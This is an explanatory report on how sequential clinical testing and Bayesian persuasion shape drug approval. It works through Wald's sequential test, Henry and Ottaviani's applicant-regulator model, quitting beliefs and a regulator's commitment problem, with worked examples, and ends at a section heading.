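# Persuading a regulator through sequential testing before market approval

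## What is being decided when a product is tested for approval?

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve it. The company pays for the clinical trials, sees the results as they come in and can give up at any time. The FDA decides whether to approve the drug, but it relies on the company for the evidence.

The trials usually run in three phases. In Phase 1, a small group, often healthy volunteers, takes the drug so that researchers can learn which doses are tolerable. Phase 2 looks for the first signs that the drug works in patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group, and usually supplies the "pivotal" trials on which an approval rests. Prasad and Makary (2026), then senior FDA officials, write in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one pivotal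 trial may cost between $30 million and $150 million. At each step, the company has to decide whether more evidence is worth the cost.

Economists treat product approval as a problem of persuasion. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) took a statistical test that Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s for a single decision-maker and divided its decisions between two parties. The applicant (the "informer") pays for the tests and wants approval, and the regulator (the "evaluator") approves or rejects the product. The paper's main application is drugs, but the model also fits a developer who tests a technology to convince a buyer, or a company division that gathers evidence to persuade headquarters to support a new product.

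### Beliefs and errors

Suppose a drug is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. The *belief* is the probability, given all results so far, that it is good. Bayes' rule revises the belief after each new result, and it is simplest in terms of odds, which are q/(1 − q) for a belief of q. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the drug is good divided by its probability if the drug is bad.

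Suppose the belief that a drug is good is 0.3 before a pivotal trial, which gives odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. A good drug passes the trial 80 percent of the time and a bad one 2.5 percent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, though typical of trial design. A pass is 0.80/0.025 = 32 times as likely for a good drug as for a bad one, so it raises the odds to 13.7 and the belief to 0.93. A failure is 0.20/0.975, or about 0.21, times as likely for a good drug as for a bad one, so it lowers the belief to 0.08.

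Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The *log-odds* of a belief q are ln(q/(1 − q)), which is zero at a belief of 0.5, positive above it and negative below. In the example they start at −0.85, and a pass adds 3.47 to give 2.62. A second, independent pass would add another 3.47 and raise the belief to 0.998. Each result changes the log-odds by a fixed amount, whatever the prior belief, and the order of the results makes no difference.

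Drug regulators have traditionally reasoned in error rates instead of beliefs, but the two approaches have moved closer. In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian statistics in drug trials. Its definition, quoted in Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Issues Guidance on Modernizing Statistical Methods for Clinical Trials* (2026), combines a prior, which holds what people knew before the study, with the study's data, as the example does. A trial can then count as a success if the resulting belief passes a set threshold. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) lists such explicit rules among the approach's practical benefits.

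The regulator can make two kinds of error. A *false approval* (type I error) puts a bad product on the market. A *false rejection* (type II error) keeps a good product off the market, including one that the applicant abandons before the regulator decides. Patients may notice a false approval when the drug harms them or fails to work, but hardly anybody notices a good drug that never reached the market.

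Prasad and Makary give the standard arithmetic for false approvals. If a company tests an inert substance, one trial favours it by chance 250 times in 10,000, and two trials both favour it only 6 times in 10,000. Requiring a second trial costs money and can also lead to more good drugs failing. If a good drug passes each trial with probability 0.8, it passes both only 64 percent of the time, so false rejections rise from 20 to 36 percent unless the company makes each trial larger.

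The 2.5 percent is the chance that a bad drug passes, not the chance that a drug which passed is bad. The second chance also depends on the starting belief, and in the example above it is about 7 percent.

### Wald's sequential test

The trials in the example have a size chosen in advance. Wald's theory, which grew out of the testing of military equipment during the Second World War, removes that restriction. In Wald (1945), *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, the decision-maker sets two limits before starting and updates the evidence after every observation. Testing stops with a favourable decision if the evidence reaches the upper limit, or an unfavourable one if it reaches the lower limit. Otherwise, the decision-maker takes another observation.

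The limits depend on the tolerated probabilities of a false approval, α, and a false rejection, β. For a signal that arrives continuously, the regulator approves when the evidence (the accumulated log of the likelihood ratio) reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and rejects when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). With α = 0.025 and β = 0.2, the limits are +3.47 and −1.58, the same amounts that a pass and a failure contributed in the fixed-size trial above. If the belief in a drug starts at 0.3, testing therefore still stops at a belief of 0.93 or 0.08, but sooner on average.

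A sequential test reaches a decision sooner on average because it stops once the evidence is clear. A fixed sample has to be large enough to settle cases in which the evidence stays mixed for a long time, so in many other cases the tester must keep collecting observations that have almost no chance of reversing the verdict. When the evidence does stay mixed, a sequential test can need more observations than the fixed sample. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error probabilities at least as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

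Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated how much time a sequential test saves over a fixed one when a noisy signal drifts upwards under one hypothesis and downwards under the other. If the drift is +1 or −1 per unit of time, with standard random noise, and both errors may be at most 5 percent, a fixed test has to run for (1.645)² = 2.71 units of time. The sequential test runs for an average of ½(1 − 2α) ln((1 − α)/α), where α is the probability of each error. This is 1.33 units, a saving of 51 percent. At 1 percent errors the saving is 58 percent. Across all error rates, as long as the two are equal, the saving lies between 36 and 75 percent. Savings near 75 percent are out of practical reach, since a 74 percent saving would need an error probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

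Approval decisions rarely have equal error rates, and when the rates differ, the saving from sequential testing depends on whether the product is good or bad. With the drug example's error rates of 2.5 and 20 percent, the formulas of Doerks and colleagues give a saving of about 37 percent when the drug is good and 63 percent when it is bad. Most of the saving comes from dropping bad products early, because the lower limit is much closer to the starting point than the upper one.

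### Two parties instead of one

Wald's decision-maker both pays for the observations and acts on them. Henry and Ottaviani separate these roles and let testing run continuously. *Diffusion Approximations for a Class of Sequential Testing Problems* (Araman and Caldentey, 2021) derives the continuous case as the limit of very many small experiments, each carrying little information. A large trial in which patients report one after another comes reasonably close to this limit.

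The product is in one of two states, good or bad, and both parties start with the same belief q₀ that it is good. While testing goes on, they watch a signal x that drifts upwards at rate μ if the product is good and downwards at rate μ if it is bad, with random noise of variance ρ² per unit of time on top. After time t the signal has a normal distribution around μt or −μt. Dividing the two densities and taking the logarithm leaves a simple expression:

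log-odds now = log-odds at the start + 2μx/ρ²

So the current level of the signal is all that anyone needs to know, and the path it took does not matter. Since x drifts at μ or −μ, the log-odds drift at

μ′ = 2μ²/ρ²

towards the truth. This is the *information rate*. Doubling the strength of the signal quadruples it, and doubling the variance of the noise halves it. At an information rate of 1, a unit of testing raises the log-odds of a good product by 1 on average, which would take a belief of 0.5 to about 0.73. The noise is considerable, however: the variance of the log-odds is 2μ′ per unit of time. At that rate a good product looks worse after one unit of testing than it did at the start in roughly one run out of four.

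Testing costs the applicant c per unit of time. Both parties discount the future at rate r, so a gain that arrives after time t is worth e^(−rt) times as much as the same gain today. The regulator pays nothing for the tests, but it still loses by waiting because the benefits of a good product arrive later. When testing ends, the payoffs are as follows, with the numbers Henry and Ottaviani use for their first figure.

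| Decision | Who | Good product | Bad product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Applicant | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Approve | Regulator | +1 | −1.5 |
| Reject | Both | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows show the conflict. The applicant gains the same amount v from approval whether or not the product is good, so it pays for evidence only because the evidence may persuade the regulator to approve. The regulator cares whether the product is good and pays nothing for the evidence.

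For comparison, Henry and Ottaviani use a *planner*, an imagined decision-maker who counts the gains and costs of both sides. The planner faces Wald's problem, and the solution has the same form: test while the belief lies between two limits, approve at the upper one and reject at the lower one. Here the limits come from the cost of testing, the cost of delay and the payoffs, whereas Wald derived his from tolerable error rates. With two parties, the regulator sets the upper limit, the *approval standard* S, which is the belief at which it approves. The applicant sets the lower limit, the *quitting belief* s, at which it abandons testing, because nobody can make a company pay for trials it no longer wants. The applicant's choice of s depends on how far away approval is and what testing costs, while the regulator's choice of S depends in part on whether it can commit itself in advance.

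### The break-even belief

One number does not depend on any of this strategy. Imagine that the regulator has to decide immediately, with no further tests. Approval at belief q is worth q times the gain from a good product minus (1 − q) times the loss from a bad one. The *break-even belief*, at which the regulator is indifferent between approving and rejecting, sets this to zero:

q × gain − (1 − q) × loss = 0, so q = loss/(gain + loss)

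If approving a good product gains the regulator 1 and approving a bad one loses it 1.5, the regulator breaks even when it believes the product is good with probability 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Immediate approval would be worth −0.25 at a belief of 0.5 and +0.5 at a belief of 0.8. The break-even odds are the loss divided by the gain. A regulator that considered a bad approval nine times as harmful as a good one is beneficial would break even at a belief of 0.9.

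A regulator that approved every product on reaching the break-even belief of 0.6 would be wrong about four approvals in ten. The harm from those four would cancel the benefit of the other six, leaving the regulator no better off than if it had rejected everything. The break-even belief is therefore the lowest at which a regulator can approve without expecting a loss, and a regulator that can require more evidence will generally do so.

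A planner breaks even on approval at a lower probability that the product is good, because the planner also counts the applicant's gain. In another of Henry and Ottaviani's examples, the regulator gains 4 from approving a good product and loses 6 from approving a bad one, so it again breaks even at a probability of 0.6. The applicant gains 1.5 from approval either way. The planner therefore gains 5.5 from a good product and loses 4.5 from a bad one, and breaks even at 0.45.

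Whether to require one trial or two depends partly on the starting belief. With a break-even belief of 0.6 and the trial from the earlier example, in which a pass multiplies the odds by 32, one pass is enough to reach break-even if the starting belief was at least 4.5 percent. Two passes are enough from about 0.15 percent. Prasad and Makary defend a single trial on the ground that modern developers rarely test substances with nearly no promise, because they know much more about how their products work than developers once did. This is a claim about the starting belief, and the case for one trial depends on whether it is true. The claim also leaves open how far above break-even the standard should be.

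### What the model takes for granted

All test results are public in Henry and Ottaviani's model. They point out that the outcome would be the same if the applicant saw the results privately and could prove them to the regulator, provided that the regulator could see how long the testing had lasted. Otherwise, an applicant could test for a long time and present only the good stretch as the full record. The model also rules out fabricated results.

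The model assumes that the company and the regulator both know how strong the signal is and start with the same belief about the drug. In practice, a company has often worked on a molecule for years before filing and may know more than it can easily prove. The model also has only two states, so every good drug is equally good. It cannot represent a drug that works a little, or one that works in some patients and harms others.

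In the model, the product's quality is fixed, so testing reveals it but does not improve it. This is a fair approximation for drugs, because the molecule tested in Phase 3 is normally the same one tested in Phase 1. It would be a poor approximation for a product that engineers repair after each failed test, because an old failure would be weak evidence about the current version.

In the model, approval and rejection are both final. Real regulators can withdraw a product later, and that possibility should affect how much evidence they want at the start. The applicant's gain from approval is also the same whether the product is good or bad, which leaves out lawsuits and lost reputation. Henry and Ottaviani defend this assumption for pharmaceuticals by noting that companies are largely shielded from liability unless they misrepresented the evidence. They add that letting the gain vary with quality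 would make the analysis harder but still tractable.

Finally, both parties are neutral towards risk, and the applicant cannot speed testing up by spending more. It can only continue or stop.

### How the FDA acquired its powers

Henry and Ottaviani motivate their different versions of the game with the history of American drug regulation, in which power moved in stages from the applicant to the regulator. In 1905 the American Medical Association set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, which checked the contents of drugs and published a list of those it accepted. The council could withhold its endorsement but could not demand more research. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 added federal penalties for adulterated or misbranded medicines, but companies could still bring a drug to market when they chose. After about 106 people died from taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a toxic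 solvent, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Companies now had to submit safety data before marketing a drug, and the FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more if the data did not satisfy it. After thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe and Canada, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 strengthened the FDA's control over drugs still under investigation. Henry and Ottaviani describe the modern agency as one that can commit to a standard before research begins, for example by fixing a margin of error.

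The amount of evidence the FDA wants has kept changing since. According to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, Congress amended the law in 1997 so that one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence could be enough. Confirmatory evidence can be, for example, animal data or results from a related disease. Two trials remained the usual expectation until February 2026, when Prasad and Makary announced that one would be the default. Both have since left office, but in June the FDA issued revised draft guidance in the same direction.

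The FDA also decides whether testing on people may begin. A company first files an Investigational New Drug application, with results from animals or from human studies abroad. The agency can respond with a clinical hold, which FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one under way. Henry and Ottaviani report that in 2013 the FDA put 8.9 percent of 1,410 applications on hold (about 125) and later authorised about half of those. The agency's drug centre had 380 holds in fiscal 2022, the most in 12 years, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises*. The FDA (2026) asked for comments on a pilot programme in which research institutions would help companies prepare applications for first trials in humans, partly to reduce the need for holds.

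Henry and Ottaviani interpret the evidence in the application as the starting belief q₀, and a hold as the regulator's refusal to let an unpromising product into testing. This interpretation fits only some holds. Common triggers listed in the National Institutes of Health guide *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) include missing safety data and problems with product quality, which a company can often fix without learning anything new about whether the drug works. The FDA can also place a hold on a trial in any of the three phases, whereas in the basic model only the applicant can stop the tests once they have started.

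## When does an applicant stop testing?

At every moment of testing, the applicant can pay for more evidence or give up. Approval is worth the same amount v to the applicant whether the product is good or bad, so it pays for tests only because the results may raise the belief that the product is good to the approval standard S. Bad results lower this belief, and the applicant gives up when it falls to the quitting belief s, where the chance of reaching S no longer justifies the cost of more testing.

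The position of s depends on the chance of reaching S before s and on how long the test will probably last. For now, S is fixed and there is no discounting, so a gain next year counts as much as a gain today.

### The chance of approval and the length of the test

Somebody who applies Bayes' rule correctly cannot expect the next result to move her belief in a particular direction. If she did, she should have moved it already. The possible final beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, therefore have to average out at the starting belief q. When testing can end only at S or s, this leaves one possible value for the chance of approval:

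chance of approval = (q − s)/(S − s)

If the belief starts at 0.3 and testing stops when it reaches 0.6 or 0.1, the chance that it stops at 0.6 is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The average final belief is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3, the same as the starting belief.

The length of the test follows from the information rate μ′, the average speed at which the log-odds move towards the truth. The distance that they travel in the right direction, divided by μ′, is therefore the average time that has passed. Nobody knows during the test which direction is right, so the log-odds count as positive with probability q and as negative with probability 1 − q. Together this gives

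f(q) = (2q − 1) ln(q/(1 − q))

expected testing time = (average of f at the final belief − f at the starting belief)/μ′

The function f measures how much evidence it takes to reach the certainty of a belief q, whether q is high or low. It is zero at a belief of 0.5, 0.34 at 0.3 or 0.7, and 2.65 at 0.05 or 0.95, and it grows without bound as the belief approaches 0 or 1. In the example with limits of 0.6 and 0.1, f averages 1.09 when testing stops. Its starting value is 0.34, so at an information rate of 1 the test lasts 1.09 − 0.34 = 0.75 units of time on average.

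Urgun and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, prove that the time formula holds for any stopping rule with a finite expected duration. They also show that no way of reporting the results can produce the same final beliefs in less time on average.

### The formula for the quitting belief

Suppose the belief has just fallen to s and the applicant considers carrying on until it either reaches S or falls by a further tiny amount ε. The chance of reaching S is about ε/(S − s), so the extra testing is worth vε/(S − s). Its expected length, from the time formula, is ε/(S − s) times

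f(S) − f(s) − f′(s)(S − s)

all divided by μ′. Here f′(s) is the slope of f at s, which is 2 ln(s/(1 − s)) − (1 − 2s)/(s(1 − s)). Each unit of time costs c. The applicant is indifferent between carrying on and quitting when the gain equals the cost, and the factor ε/(S − s) then drops out of both sides:

f(S) − f(s) − f′(s)(S − s) = vμ′/c

On the right-hand side, v/c is how long the applicant could test before the cost equaled the whole gain from approval. Multiplying by μ′ converts that time into evidence, so the right-hand side is the amount of evidence the applicant could pay for with the gain from approval.

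The left-hand side is the amount of evidence the applicant should expect to gather per approval if it continues from s. Most attempts from such a low belief fail, so one success takes about (S − s)/ε attempts. Each failure uses about −f′(s)ε of evidence, which is positive because f slopes downward at low beliefs. Together the failures use −f′(s)(S − s). The remaining part, f(S) − f(s), corrects for the one attempt that ends at S instead of near s. Below the quitting belief, an approval would require more evidence than it is worth.

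The function f is bowl-shaped, and the left-hand side is the height of f at S above the line tangent to f at s. This height grows as s moves further from S, so an applicant with cheap tests, fast learning or a valuable product has a lower quitting belief.

The starting belief does not appear in the formula. An applicant whose belief has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 faces the same decision as one that started at 0.2, because money already spent cannot be recovered. The starting belief matters only for whether testing begins. If it is below s, the applicant runs no tests.

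### A higher standard makes the applicant quit earlier

If the regulator asks for more evidence by raising S, the gap between the bowl and the line widens, while the value of an approval on the right-hand side stays the same. So s must rise to restore equality. Henry and Ottaviani prove the same result for their full model with discounting. Economists call the two pieces of information strategic substitutes for the applicant, because it provides less evidence before giving up when it has to provide more to win approval.

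The table illustrates this with values calculated from the formula, using a gain from approval of v = 1.7, a testing cost of c = 0.17 and an information rate of 1. The gain from approval therefore equals the cost of 10 units of testing. The belief starts at 0.3.

| Approval standard S | Quitting belief s | Chance of approval | Bad products approved | Good products abandoned | Average testing time |
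|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.055 | 45% | 26% | 10% | 1.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.084 | 30% | 9% | 20% | 1.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.126 | 21% | 1.5% | 33% | 1.36 |

When the standard rises from 0.8 to 0.95, false approvals almost disappear, but the share of good products that the applicant abandons more than triples. Much of that increase occurs because the applicant responds to the stricter standard by quitting sooner. If it still quit at 0.055 under the 0.95 standard, it would abandon only 13 percent of good products, and the average test would last 2.2 units instead of 1.36. Average testing time hardly changes between the two standards, although the regulator demands far stronger evidence under the stricter one.

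When tests are expensive, a stricter standard can stop research from starting. If tests cost five times as much, an applicant with a starting belief of 0.3 would still test against a standard of 0.6, and would quit if its belief fell to 0.19. It would not start testing if the standard were above about 0.77.

A larger gain from approval, v, lowers the belief at which an applicant quits. With the original costs and a standard of 0.8, doubling v halves that belief, from 0.084 to 0.042. So a company that expects a large market keeps testing after results that would make a company with a small market stop, even if both products are equally promising and the regulator treats them alike.

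### What discounting adds

With Henry and Ottaviani's discount rate r, the applicant's expected payoff becomes

Ψv − (1 − ψ − Ψ)c/r

Ψ is the present value of a dollar that the applicant receives when the belief reaches S, provided the applicant has not already quit. ψ is the present value of a dollar that the applicant receives if and when it quits. The present cost of paying c forever is c/r, and subtracting ψ and Ψ from 1 accounts for the applicant no longer paying once the test ends.

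Two constants carry the effect of discounting:

R₁ = ½(1 − √(1 + 4r/μ′)) and R₂ = ½(1 + √(1 + 4r/μ′))

If D is the distance in log-odds from the quitting belief to the approval standard, and d the distance from the quitting belief to the current belief, then for a good product

Ψ = (e^(−R₁d) − e^(−R₂d))/(e^(−R₁D) − e^(−R₂D))

With no discounting, R₁ is 0 and R₂ is 1, and Ψ becomes the probability that a good product reaches the standard. Ψ depends on r and μ′ only through their ratio, so halving the discount rate has the same effect on Ψ as doubling the speed of learning.

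At the quitting belief, the marginal gain from persisting again equals its marginal cost. Henry and Ottaviani's first proposition shows that, as before, the quitting belief does not depend on the current belief and rises with S. Their online appendix gives the exact equation and checks that the solution is a maximum.

Discounting makes the applicant quit earlier, because the applicant pays for tests now and gains from approval later. The effect is small when approval is close. With the table's numbers and a discount rate of 0.1, the quitting belief rises from 0.055 to 0.059 for a standard of 0.6, but from 0.126 to 0.153 for a standard of 0.95.

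Impatience alone never makes an applicant quit. If tests were free, the applicant would lose nothing by continuing. Henry and Ottaviani show that the belief at which the applicant quits falls to zero as the testing cost c does, whatever the discount rate.

### When the applicant can ask only once

So far S has been a given number. The simplest arrangement in which the players' choices determine it is *applicant authority*, where the applicant tests for as long as it likes, then asks for approval once, and the regulator can only say yes or no. Henry and Ottaviani think this describes the years after 1905, when the American Medical Association's council screened drugs.

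A regulator that must decide immediately approves at or above the break-even belief. The applicant knows this, so it stops testing and applies for approval once the belief reaches break-even, since more testing would cost money and could only put the approval at risk. The standard is therefore the break-even belief, and the quitting belief is the applicant's best response to it.

The regulator gains nothing from the research. Approvals at the break-even belief bring it no net gain, so it does no better than if it had rejected every application. If the belief starts above break-even, the applicant asks for approval immediately, and the regulator gets what it would have got without any tests.

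The applicant's power comes from being allowed only one request, so the regulator can't refuse and wait for more evidence. At the break-even belief, approval is worth zero to the regulator, so it loses nothing by refusing. If the applicant could return with more evidence, the regulator would prefer to refuse, and the applicant would have to keep testing.

### Bayesian persuasion

The persuader also gets all the benefit in a well-known model without time or testing costs, Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. The judge gets 1 for convicting the guilty or acquitting the innocent and 0 otherwise. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must report its result honestly.

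The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without an investigation, she acquits everybody. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead her to convict 30 of 100 such defendants.

The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. Suppose it incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability 0.5, and the judge, who knows how the investigation works, convicts. She convicts 60 people although she knows that only 30 are guilty. She is right 70 times out of 100 (30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals), which is how often she would be right if she acquitted everyone.

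The judge updates by Bayes' rule, but Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the rule restricts only the average of her final beliefs, which must equal her prior of 0.3. Here her final belief in guilt is 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and 0 in the other 40 percent, which averages 0.3. The prosecutor can choose any spread of beliefs with that average, and he does best by bringing as many cases as possible just up to the threshold.

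The same reasoning limits how often a drug company can win approval. If the starting belief is 0.3 and the regulator breaks even at 0.6, no honest experiment can lead to approval more than half the time. In general, the limit is the starting belief divided by the break-even belief.

Kamenica and Gentzkow find such limits by plotting the persuader's payoff against the belief, then drawing the lowest curve on or above it that never bends upwards. The applicant's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.6 and v from there on, so the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to v at 0.6, then stays flat. Its height at 0.3 is v/2.

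Henry and Ottaviani prove that applicant authority has the same limit. As the testing cost and the discount rate go to zero, the applicant's expected payoff approaches v times the starting belief divided by the break-even belief. In the illustration above, the chance of approval against a standard of 0.6 is 45 percent. If testing costs a tenth as much, the quitting belief drops to 0.006 and the chance rises to 49.5 percent. If testing were free, the chance would reach its limit of 50 percent, and every good product would be approved along with 29 percent of the bad ones.

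This is surprising, because the prosecutor seems to be in a much stronger position than the applicant. He can design any investigation and must stick to it. If he could order another test whenever the first one cleared a defendant, the judge would discount the incriminating results. The applicant can only continue or stop one given kind of test, and it makes no commitment. But it doesn't need one, because it never wants to break the plan. At the break-even belief it has no reason to continue, and at any lower belief it has no reason to stop if testing is free. It also cannot misreport results, since they are all public.

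An applicant with only one kind of test loses nothing, because choosing when to stop can replace choosing the experiment. Henry and Ottaviani cite a result by Morris and Strack that, for any distribution of final beliefs whose average equals the initial belief, some rule for when to stop observing a noisy signal will produce that distribution.

The link still holds when testing is costly. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013), in *Costly Persuasion*, extend their method to experiments whose cost is proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy. Without discounting, the applicant's testing cost is also proportional to an expected change, but in f instead of entropy. One can therefore treat the whole sequence of tests as a single experiment that the applicant buys at a price, which is why the applicant's problem has such a simple solution.

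### An earlier model: influence by ignorance

Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo studied the power to stop before either of these papers. In *A Theory of Influence* (2005), the working paper of an article published in 2007, a "leader" collects free signals that everybody sees, while a second person waits to decide. Each signal points to the true state with a probability somewhat above one half. Their standard example is the chair of a hiring committee, who can ask for another reference letter or call the vote. Henry and Ottaviani describe applicant authority as the continuous-time version of this model, with costs and discounting added.

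Brocas and Carrillo derived the formula for the chance of reaching one limit before the other. In their example, a committee starts with a belief of 0.5 that the candidate is good and hires if that belief reaches 2/3. A chair who wants to hire regardless can then get a bad candidate hired half the time.

That number does not depend on how accurate the signals are. A more accurate signal is more likely to be right, but it also misleads more when it is wrong, and the two effects cancel. Accuracy does matter in the applicant's problem, because tests cost money and more accurate tests lead to either limit sooner.

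Committee members learn nothing from the chair's decision to stop. In models with private information, silence is suspicious because the silent party may be hiding something. Here everyone has seen the same evidence, so stopping shows only that the chair likes the current belief or fears the next result. A press release from the authors' university, *Too much information?* (2008), applies this to a drug company that must publish every study. If early trials show no short-term side effects, the company may decide not to run a follow-up.

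In one extension relevant to regulation, the decision-maker has a middle option that the leader likes less than the best outcome but more than the worst. The leader may then stop after bad news to secure the middle option, even though further signals are free. Suppose the middle option is available from a belief of 0.4 and the best one from 0.6. At 0.4, continuing would raise the belief to 0.6 two times in three, so the leader stops if the middle option is worth more than two thirds of the best one. Similarly, a regulator that could grant a narrow approval on weak evidence might receive less evidence.

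In the other extension, the decision-maker can find out the truth herself at a cost. Suppose the threshold is 2/3, a correct decision is worth 1.5 to her, and finding out the truth costs her 0.3. The leader then has to continue until the belief reaches 0.8, because at any belief between 2/3 and 0.8 the decision-maker would investigate. In equilibrium she never investigates, but the possibility lowers the leader's chance of success from 75 to 62.5 percent. She gets more evidence when her cost is lower. The FDA has little of this leverage because it relies on the company for its evidence.

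All of this depends on the committee making a yes-or-no decision with a threshold. If its probability of hiring rose linearly with its belief, the chair could not gain by controlling the discussion, because the effects of good and bad news would cancel out on average.

### Would blurred results serve the applicant better?

The prosecutor gains from a deliberately imprecise investigation, but Urgun and Whitmeyer find that an applicant does not need to blur its results by releasing them late, in coarse categories or with added noise. In their model, the persuader can do all of this under a reporting rule that it fixes in advance, and the cost of delay rises at a constant or increasing pace. An open record with a suitable stopping rule achieves whatever a blurred report achieves, at no greater expected cost.

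This supports the assumption in Henry and Ottaviani's model that test results are public. But Urgun and Whitmeyer's theorem covers the applicant's problem only without discounting, because they subtract the cost of delay from the gain, whereas discounting shrinks the gain itself. The theorem also requires what they call clock domination, meaning that by any given date the public must not have learned more than it could have from watching the tests openly.

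The condition fails in an example where a persuader tests in silence until a certain date and keeps only one fact, whether the evidence is favourable on balance. That fact alone would move a belief of 0.5 to 2/3 if favourable and 1/3 if not, and the threshold is just below 2/3. The persuader releases the fact very quickly, shortly before a deadline after which delay substantially reduces its payoff, and succeeds half the time. A persuader who tested openly would reach the threshold by the deadline less often, because the regulator could see when results were only weakly favourable, whereas the summary groups them with strongly favourable ones.

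The result also depends on the regulator being passive. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2020) studies a persuader who chooses at each moment what kind of evidence to look for, and a listener who can stop listening. Neither can commit to future actions. According to Urgun and Whitmeyer's summary, as the costs approach zero, some equilibria approach the prosecutor's outcome and others approach full disclosure. Low testing costs therefore no longer guarantee that the persuader keeps the whole gain when the listener has a real choice.

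### A laboratory test

Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, in *Information gatekeepers* (2011), ran an experiment on a related game to test whether people stop collecting evidence when the theory predicts. Two adversaries wanted opposite decisions, and each could spend resources on public information to sway a decision-maker. The theory predicts that when one side's costs go up, that side collects less evidence and the other collects more.

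Behaviour over 40 matches was close to the theory's predictions. Participants bought more information when their own cost was low and when the opponent's cost was high. About 15 percent of decisions were mistakes by the theory's standard. Over-sampling, at a rate of 39 percent, was much more common than under-sampling, at 8 percent. The overall figure lies between the two, so they are presumably rates within different sets of decisions, with the first measuring how often people continued when they should have stopped and the second how often they stopped when they should have continued. Sampling declined smoothly around the belief at which the theory predicts stopping, instead of ending abruptly there, and participants showed little sign of learning over the matches.

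Henry and Ottaviani cite the experiment as evidence that information at one end substitutes for information at the other. It is indirect evidence for their model, because a drug company has no opponent who takes over the testing when it gives up, and nobody in the experiment faced an approval standard. If companies also tended to over-sample, they would keep testing somewhat longer after bad news than the formula predicts, and a strict standard would discourage less testing than the table suggests.

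## How strict should the regulator be, and must it keep its word?

Under applicant authority, the regulator gains nothing from the tests because it can only say yes or no to a single request. If the regulator instead sets the approval standard S itself, a higher standard makes each approval safer but also makes the applicant quit sooner, and the regulator has no other source of evidence.

### What a stricter standard does to testing

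In this example, a product starts at a belief of 0.40. The regulator's payoffs from approval are again +1 and −1.5, so it breaks even at 0.60. At an information rate of 1, approval is worth as much to the applicant as 4 units of testing cost. Neither side discounts the future. The table shows this report's own calculations, using the formulas in the previous section. The regulator's payoff is the chance of approval times the value of approving at S, which is 2.5S − 1.5.

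| Approval standard S | Quitting belief s | Good products lost | Bad products approved | Average testing time | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.12 | 12% | 39% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 33% | 11% | 0.77 | 0.169 |
| 0.84 | 0.22 | 39% | 7.7% | 0.75 | 0.174 |
| 0.90 | 0.27 | 54% | 3.4% | 0.64 | 0.153 |
| 0.95 | 0.35 | 80% | 0.7% | 0.31 | 0.073 |
| above 0.967 | – | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

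The average test gets longer as the standard rises to about 0.79, then gets shorter. A higher standard lengthens the runs that succeed but lets fewer succeed, and above 0.79 the second effect is larger. At a standard of 0.95, the average test is only half as long as at 0.60. The applicant quits there when the belief falls to 0.35, so a product that starts at 0.40 is dropped after only slightly disappointing early results. Above about 0.967 the applicant does not start testing. When tests are cheaper, as in the previous section's table, average test length peaks at a higher standard.

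The regulator does best with a standard of 0.84. Its payoff would be 0.40 if it knew the truth, and even the best standard gives it less than half of that. Setting the standard 0.11 too high, at 0.95, reduces the regulator's payoff by 58 percent, compared with 22 percent for setting it 0.11 too low, at 0.73.

A lower standard also leads applicants to test weaker products. When the standard drops from 0.84 to 0.60, the starting point above which they test a product falls from 0.22 to 0.12. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) argues that looser FDA standards likewise encourage companies to run more trials of less promising drugs. In this model the extra testing does not hurt the regulator, because it pays nothing for the trials and approves only at S. It would matter to a regulator that counted the cost of trials or the patients they use up.

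### The temptation to raise the standard

Suppose the regulator announces an approval standard of 0.84, and the applicant tests until the belief reaches it. Approving now is worth 0.60 to the regulator. If it raises the standard to 0.95 instead, the applicant will keep testing, because it is close to approval and would now quit only if the belief fell to 0.35. The regulator's expected payoff rises to 0.71, and the applicant's expected profit falls from the full value of approval to 55 percent of it.

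At the start, the regulator has a reason to be lenient, because a lower standard keeps the applicant testing after bad results. Once the results are good, that reason is gone, because the applicant has already done the testing. Henry and Ottaviani say that the regulator's best plan is not dynamically consistent, meaning that the regulator would not choose the same plan again later.

An applicant that foresees the change will act from the start as if the standard were 0.95. It quits at 0.35, abandons 80 percent of good products, and leaves the regulator with a payoff of 0.073 instead of 0.174. So the regulator is worse off being free to change the standard, even though each change would look sensible at the time.

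### When the regulator can always ask for more

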